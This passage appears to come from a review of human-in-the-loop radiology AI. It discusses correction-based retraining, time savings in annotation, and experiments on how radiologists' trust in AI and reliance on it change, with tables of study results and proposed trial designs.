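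*Active learning for accuracy enhancement of semantic segmentation with CNN-corrected label curations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports scores for each round, as well as times, for outlining kidney tumours and four parts of the kidney on CT. The team began with 20 kidneys outlined by hand, then added 20 and finally 10 more with corrected AI drafts.

| Structure | Dice, round 1 | Dice, round 2 | Dice, round 3 | Minutes by hand | Minutes correcting |
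|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artery | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 41 | 22 |
| Vein | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 35 | 23 |
| Ureter | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 24 | 5 |
| Kidney tissue | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 26 | 18 |
| Tumour | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 22 | 5 |
| All five | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 149 | 73 |

The average Dice score rose by about 0.17, nearly all of it in the second round. None of the changes was statistically significant, because the final test set had only ten kidneys and the scores varied widely. The model probably improved on tumours, where its scores started near zero. Its scores on kidney tissue had no room to improve, and radiologists could have stopped correcting those annotations after the first round.

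Correcting took 51% less time than outlining by hand, but Kim and colleagues don't state how many kidneys or annotators they timed. The tumour times are puzzling because a draft with a Dice score of 0.11, or even 0.53, should need extensive redrawing, yet correcting it took five minutes instead of 22. Even so, the corrected outlines differed considerably from the drafts, and the annotators seem to have fixed most of what was wrong. The surfaces of the corrected outlines differed from hand-drawn ones by 0.86 mm (root-mean-square distance), compared with 2.22 mm for the uncorrected drafts.

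Kim and colleagues call their method active learning, but the model did not choose which kidneys people should correct. The model improved because it was trained on more labelled kidneys. If the team had outlined the extra 30 by hand, it might have improved just as much, though the labelling would have taken about twice as long.

### Feedback from the clinic

Dikici and colleagues tried the third of their three stages of maturity for hospital AI on a model that detects brain metastases (cancers that have spread to the brain) on MRI. As radiologists reviewed the model's output, the number of annotated datasets grew from 93 to 217. After retraining, false marks fell from 14.2 to 9.12 per patient, a reduction of 36%.

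This is one of the few published results in which radiologists' feedback on a detector's marks measurably improved the detector. But the training set also more than doubled, and adding 124 new scans labelled from scratch might have reduced the false marks as much. The improved detector still made nine false marks per patient, which is a lot for a radiologist to dismiss.

The result allows a rough estimate of when feedback saves as much time as it takes. If reviewing each of the 124 additional scans took ten minutes and dismissing a false mark takes three seconds (both figures are invented), the review took about 21 hours, and five fewer false marks per patient save 15 seconds. The time saved would equal the review time after about 5,000 patients. A single hospital might need years to scan that many people with suspected brain metastases, but a product used in 100 hospitals could reach that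 number within weeks, though only a small part of the time saved would go to the radiologists who made the corrections.

Savings in outlining time matter even less in the reading room. A radiologist looking for kidney stones would never outline the kidneys by hand, so a tool that makes outlining 90% faster saves no time on that scan, and checking its outline would add time. The large percentage savings apply to building datasets and to work such as radiotherapy planning, where someone has to produce the outline anyway.

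No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained a deployed radiology model on corrections from routine use and then tested the new version prospectively, on patients scanned afterwards. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026), a paper on eye images, notes that most human-in-the-loop studies in the wider field cover three retraining cycles or fewer, and that long-term use in routine clinical work is under-studied. Three cycles are too few to reveal the slow build-up of uncaught errors.

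Simulations come closer to the clinical setting, but a good score is easier to get in them. Sporring describes HiTTA, a 2024 method that updates a model after each corrected eye image and uses the updated model on later images. Its Dice score was 0.911 with feedback and 0.872 without. The corrections were outlines that ophthalmologists had already drawn for other purposes. For each image, the researchers also counted the better of two predictions, one from the original part of the model and one from the part that had learned the doctors' preferences. A hospital couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know which prediction was better until somebody had outlined the image.

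### When a radiologist helps the AI with one patient

AI can also gain from a radiologist's input without retraining. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) tested this on a difficult task in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*. Doctors often inject a contrast agent, gadolinium, before part of a brain MRI because it makes some tumours light up, or "enhance". The researchers asked 11 consultant radiologists and a model to predict whether a tumour would enhance from the scans taken before the injection. Each radiologist read 100 cases, and the tumour enhanced in half of them.

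A formula then combined the model's prediction with the radiologist's yes-or-no answer and confidence rating from 1 to 10. The researchers tuned how much weight the radiologist's answer received and how unsure the model had to be before the answer counted. They tuned and tested the formula on separate cases.

| Who decides | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist who sees the model's prediction | 0.743 |
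| Model alone | 0.824 |
| Model with the radiologist's answer | 0.841 |

The model's gain was 0.017. Its sensitivity fell from 0.920 to 0.910, and its specificity, the share of non-enhancing cases it got right, rose from 0.727 to 0.779. Over the 1,100 readings, that means about 29 fewer false alarms and five or six more missed tumours. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed tumour does, since a patient might go without an injection that would have shown the tumour more clearly.

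The model's confidence intervals with help (0.791 to 0.891) and without it (0.774 to 0.874) overlap widely. Every interval that Ruffle and colleagues give for the model's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity also extends exactly 0.05 either side of the score, which is suspicious because these measures should have different margins of error. A paired test on the same cases would have been more informative.

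The radiologists were also faster with the model's prediction, averaging 30.6 seconds per case compared with 45.6 without it. But they always read their 100 cases without the prediction first and saw the same cases again within a week, so practice and memory could explain part of the gain in both speed and accuracy.

None of this changed the model's parameters, so the model needs a radiologist every time. In a correction loop, the radiologist does the work once and later patients may benefit, provided the correction was right and retraining preserved it. A hospital could do both, and Ruffle and colleagues' method would also produce useful training data if the radiologists recorded their answers before seeing the model's and the contrast scan later showed which answers were right.

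### Equal hours of correcting and fresh labelling

In the most useful comparison, two groups of radiologists would work the same number of hours. One group would correct AI drafts, and the other would label new scans from scratch. The developers would train a copy of the same starting model on each set of labels, then test both models on scans that other people had labelled without AI.

Correcting a model's drafts can produce more labels than drawing them from scratch in the same time. At RootPainter3D's speeds, 40 hours would produce about 340 hearts outlined by hand, or about 1,180 corrected ones if the model were already as good as it was at the end. But labels drawn from scratch don't inherit the draft's mistakes, and a radiologist who reads an unmarked scan may find nodules that the model missed. Either kind of label could produce the better model, and which one does may differ between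 outlining a heart and finding a nodule.

Researchers testing RootPainter, the 2D program that preceded RootPainter3D, gave both annotation methods the same amount of time, which few studies do. Marking the model's errors produced a squared correlation 0.05 higher than full outlining. But Sporring reports standard errors of 0.04 and 0.07 for the two results, so chance could easily explain the difference. The results are also consistent with a substantial advantage for either method. The annotators did the corrective marking first each time, so practice may have helped them with the full outlining.

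Most other studies can't fill this gap. Lüth and colleagues used existing outlines in their benchmarks, so they have no data on radiologists' time. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that researchers rarely report labelling time per image, and almost never report the total cost of labelling a dataset in comparable units.

Substitutes for time, such as click counts, can mislead. In CEREALS, a 2018 simulation that Sporring reviews, software chose which regions of street-scene images to label. When it considered only uncertainty, it reached 95% of the accuracy of full labelling with 33.8% of the clicks. When it also predicted how many clicks each region would need, it reached the same accuracy with 17.1%. But click counts leave out the time spent looking, which may be most of the work for a radiologist checking a good draft.

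A fair test must therefore time everything the radiologists do, including opening scans, searching for errors, waiting for the software and labelling the first batch by hand. It would also need more than one radiologist per method, since individuals differ widely in speed. The experiment would not be especially expensive by the standards of medical research. If each radiologist worked 40 hours, two groups of ten would take 800 hours, less than half a year's work for one person.

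## Measured effects on radiologists' trust and reliance

A retrained model can be more accurate and still do patients little good if radiologists ignore its correct marks or accept its wrong ones. Correcting a model might also change how much radiologists trust it, even before retraining. Most experiments on this question tested people other than radiologists on other tasks, and "trust" has at least three different meanings across them.

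### Stated confidence, willingness to use and appropriate reliance

| What the study measures | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Questionnaire | Agreement with "The system performs reliably" |
| Willingness to use | Choices or stated plans | Choosing the AI's answers over one's own when money depends on accuracy |
| Appropriate reliance | Comparing the person's answers with the AI's and with the truth | Following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong |

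Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, quote a common definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. They measure it with three statements that people rate from 1 to 7. They also ask people to estimate the model's accuracy, because earlier research found that this estimate influences trust. Unlike a trust rating, the estimate can be compared with the model's actual accuracy.

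Appropriate reliance needs two numbers. Suppose an AI answers yes or no on 100 scans and is right on 80 of them:

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right | 75 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Follows the AI overall | 80% | 80% |
| Ends up with the right answer | 90 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Both radiologists have the same acceptance rate and might give the same trust rating, but only A relies on the AI well. Agreement with the AI counts as reliance only if the radiologist would have answered differently alone, so careful experiments record the radiologist's answer before showing the AI's.

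### People use an imperfect forecast more if they can adjust it

The best-known evidence that control makes people more willing to use an algorithm is in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Participants predicted real high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and earned more money for smaller errors. They could use forecasts from a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

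In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. The second experiment, with 816 people online, found that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Among people who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust forecasts by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust them by only 2.

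In these two experiments, people chose before they had seen the model make mistakes. In the third, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and then chose how to make the next ten. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use its forecasts unchanged in the next round (30%, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it). Part of this difference may be because the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how inaccurate their own judgement was.

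These experiments measured willingness to use the model through choices with real money at stake, which is better evidence than a questionnaire. But the participants changed only the forecasts, and the model never learned from their changes. Radiologists can also overrule any mark in the report, so no one in the clinic is really in the position of the participants who couldn't change the forecasts. The results are good reason to give radiologists marks they can edit rather than results they can only accept or reject. They don't show that radiologists would trust a model more because it later learned from their edits.

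### Pathologists who could steer an image search

Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment that is closer to radiology because its participants were doctors. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, they describe SMILY, a search tool they built for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. The pathologist gives SMILY an image of a new sample, and it finds similar images from patients with a known diagnosis. If the results are similar in the wrong way, the pathologist can crop the image to the part that matters, pick out good results and ask for more like them, or move a slider for a feature such as fused glands.

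Twelve pathologists each assessed three prostate images with SMILY and three with an ordinary image search, then rated both tools from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Ordinary search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Benevolence (serving the user's interests) | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| "I would continue using it in my practice" | 2.67 | 5.58 |

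All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. Their diagnoses were not significantly more or less accurate with it, but 36 readings per tool were enough to detect only a large difference. Their stated confidence and willingness to use the tool rose a great deal, but there was no evidence that they relied on it more wisely.

Better images, as well as control, may have led people to trust SMILY more and rate it higher. In a separate blinded test, pathologists found that the refinement tools brought up more of the feature the user wanted. Like the forecasting model, SMILY's network kept the same parameters throughout.

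When a result looked odd, some pathologists cropped out the part of the image they suspected of misleading the algorithm and searched again, to check whether the algorithm was wrong or they had overlooked something. A radiologist who can only accept or reject a box cannot test in this way whether to rely on the algorithm. Cai and colleagues warn that the search-refinement tools could also feed confirmation bias if doctors keep refining until the results support what they already believe.

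### Redrawing boxes made a model seem less accurate

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found the opposite effect in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around what a model had supposedly identified as human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and had deliberately made errors in 18 of the images. One group deleted false boxes and drew missing ones, and believed that the model learned from this between rounds. The other group only said whether each image was boxed correctly.

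The people who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy and lower trust ratings. Both differences were statistically significant but fairly small, explaining about 4% of the variation in the estimates and 5% in trust. For some participants, the accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, as if their corrections were improving the model. They noticed the improvement, but the experiment found no significant effect on their trust.

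Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error takes time and effort, so people remember the errors better than the correct results. But only the group that corrected boxes expected the model to learn, so the two groups differed in their beliefs as well as their actions.

The 2026 paper separates the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of believing that the model learns. Some of its 107 participants corrected boxes and others only judged them, and half of each group believed that the model was learning. This belief had no significant effect on trust or on estimated accuracy. Correcting boxes made people think that the model had got worse over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment neither difference was statistically significant. The paper reused two of its four groups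 from the 2020 experiment, so it is only partly a new test.

The paper's other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a program that classified passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook. It listed the five words that most influenced each classification, and some participants replaced these with words they thought more relevant. Correcting the program had no significant effect on trust, and people in every group thought the program was improving when it was not.

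Honeycutt and colleagues think that the type of correction explains the difference. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so correcting it means fixing an obvious mistake. Choosing the best five words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels more like teaching the program your own way of thinking. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the two types of correction within one experiment. Unlike the face detector, the text program also gave reasons for its answers, which could contribute to the difference.

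### Why the results can differ

Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would use a model, while Honeycutt and colleagues measured what people thought of one. Someone can think less of a model after fixing its mistakes and still prefer it to one whose mistakes can't be fixed.

Participants also had different reasons to make changes. In the forecasting task, an adjustment could earn them more money, and a pathologist who refined a search got better images at once. The people who redrew boxes around faces got nothing except, supposedly, a better model in the next round. Radiologists benefit immediately when they shorten a wrong measurement before it enters the report, but not when they tidy an outline only for the training set. If this explanation is right, asking for extra corrections is more likely to lower trust than letting radiologists make the ones they need anyway.

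Lower trust isn't always harmful. Reminders of a model's mistakes could help radiologists who are prone to automation bias. None of Honeycutt's participants had to make a decision with the model's help, so the experiments can't show whether their reliance would have improved or worsened.

### Eight radiologists and a prostate cancer model

Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, 2025) measured reliance directly. Eight practising radiologists from the US, Turkey and Italy looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans of patients whose biopsy results were known. In the first experiment, each radiologist read 75 cases, gave an answer for each, saw the AI's answer and any outline it had drawn, and could then change their own answer.

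At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw a summary of how accurate they had been alone, how accurate the AI had been, and how accurate they had been with its help. They then read 100 cases, 50 of them from the first experiment, and saw the AI's answer from the start. On the 50 shared cases, the results were as follows:

| | Accuracy | Median seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 62.5% | 123 |
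| With AI, after answering alone | 65.7% | 145 |
| With AI from the start, after the summary | 64.7% | 116 |
| AI alone | 70.0% | – |

The AI helped the radiologists, but they remained less accurate than the AI alone. The summary and the new reading order did not significantly change their accuracy. Both changes came at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

The published counts also make it possible to calculate how well the radiologists relied on the AI across all the cases:

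| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI overall | 453/600 = 75.5% | 627/800 = 78.4% |
| Followed it when it was right | 333/416 = 80.0% | 496/608 = 81.6% |
| Overruled it when it was wrong | 64/184 = 34.8% | 61/192 = 31.8% |

The radiologists followed the AI slightly more in the second experiment, whether it was right or wrong. Half the cases were new, so these small differences may not reflect a real change in reliance. The paper's text reports that radiologists were right 87.3% of the time when they followed the AI in the second experiment, but the counts give 496/627, or 79.1%.

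Chen and colleagues conclude that the radiologists relied on the AI too little. In the first experiment, a radiologist's own answer differed from the AI's in 181 readings. The AI was right in 109 of these, but the radiologist switched to its answer in only 29. In the other 72, the radiologist was right at first but switched to the AI's wrong answer in eight. The radiologists' accuracy would have risen from 66.2% to 69.3% if they had always adopted the AI's answer, and to 81.3% if they had always known which answer to believe. They therefore had much more to gain from recognising the AI's mistakes than from following it more often. They also differed greatly in how often they switched. One did so in six of eight disagreements, and another in two of 23.

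In the second experiment, radiologists rejected the AI's finding of cancer 72 times and were right 46 times (64%). They reported cancer where the AI had found none 101 times and were right only 15 times (15%). Radiologists may reasonably prefer an unnecessary biopsy to a missed cancer, but retraining the model to treat all these added cancers as missed findings would mostly have taught it to raise false alarms. The 15 correct additions were still valuable, because the AI missed cancer in only 32 readings, all from the same four patients.

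The eight radiologists' average trust rating fell from 3 out of 5 after the first experiment to 2.5 after the second, although they followed the AI slightly more in the second. They still rated their likelihood of using AI in future at 3.75. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance, but a hospital that used only a questionnaire might have concluded that its radiologists were relying on the AI less.

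The paper's significance tests probably make the AI's advantage look more certain than it is. The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 64.7% to 73.8% for the AI's accuracy in the first experiment. But the AI answered only 75 cases, and the interval for 75 independent cases would be about 58% to 79%.

### What radiologists expect from feedback

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a survey of 1,041 radiologists and residents in which 37% named lack of trust in AI as an obstacle to using it. The review proposes that AI adapt to radiologists' feedback while radiologists learn when to trust it. The radiologist in Thailand who wanted to flag repeated mistakes seemed to hope for something similar.

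When a model is locked, radiologists see no result from their corrections until the next version, and they may lose some trust in the model while they wait. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input, and less when the leader ignored it. They also cite studies of software whose users became frustrated when they couldn't see what their feedback had changed, or expected bigger changes than the software could make.

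Software could tell radiologists which version will include a correction, or why the developers left it out. Honest explanations might prevent some frustration, but promising that the model will learn may not be enough to increase trust. In the 2026 experiment with faces, people who believed the model would learn trusted it no more than the others did, although the model did not actually improve.

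In the exit surveys from the prostate experiments, radiologists wanted better results on small lesions and in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. Retraining on corrected scans might help with both. They also wanted the AI to give the probability of cancer and to use PI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting prostate MRI, which would require changes to the product as well as more corrected outlines.

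### From online workers to a trial with radiologists

The online workers spent under half an hour on easy tasks that affected no patients. Radiologists use the same product for months, often disagree about the right answer, and have information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that limiting people's adjustments may not improve accuracy when those people have important information that the algorithm lacks, and they call for research with professional forecasters. The pathologists in Cai's study resemble radiologists more closely, but they were searching for comparison images, not checking marks on a patient's scan.

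The explanation based on types of correction can at least be tested in radiology. Rejecting a box around a heart monitor lead might lower trust, since it resembles deleting a false face, while redrawing the hazy edge of a tumour might not, since it involves more judgement.

None of these experiments retrained a model on the participants' corrections. A direct trial would have to separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of getting a better model. Researchers could randomly assign half the radiologists to correct the AI's marks and the other half to read with the AI as usual. After several months, half of each group would receive a version retrained on the corrections, and the rest would keep the old one. If only the radiologists who had made corrections gained trust in the new version, then making corrections would affect trust, whereas an equal gain in both groups would more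 likely be due to the better model.

To measure reliance, the researchers would need test cases with known answers, and the radiologists would answer each one before seeing the AI's marks. Both versions should make some of the same wrong marks, so that every group faces them. If one group overruled 35% of wrong marks and another 50%, the trial would need about 170 wrong marks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same radiologist tend to be similar. Twenty radiologists per group with 20 wrong marks each would give 400 per group. At the prostate model's error rate, that means about 80 cases per radiologist, or two to three hours of reading at the speed of the second experiment.

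The researchers should repeat the test over several months and after each update. The 2026 review suggests that radiologists who distrust an AI at first may come to rely on it too much as they get used to it. It also cites an experiment with 30 radiologists and residents in which a more accurate AI improved their performance but made them more likely to accept its suggestions. If retraining makes the AI more accurate, radiologists may therefore become less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.
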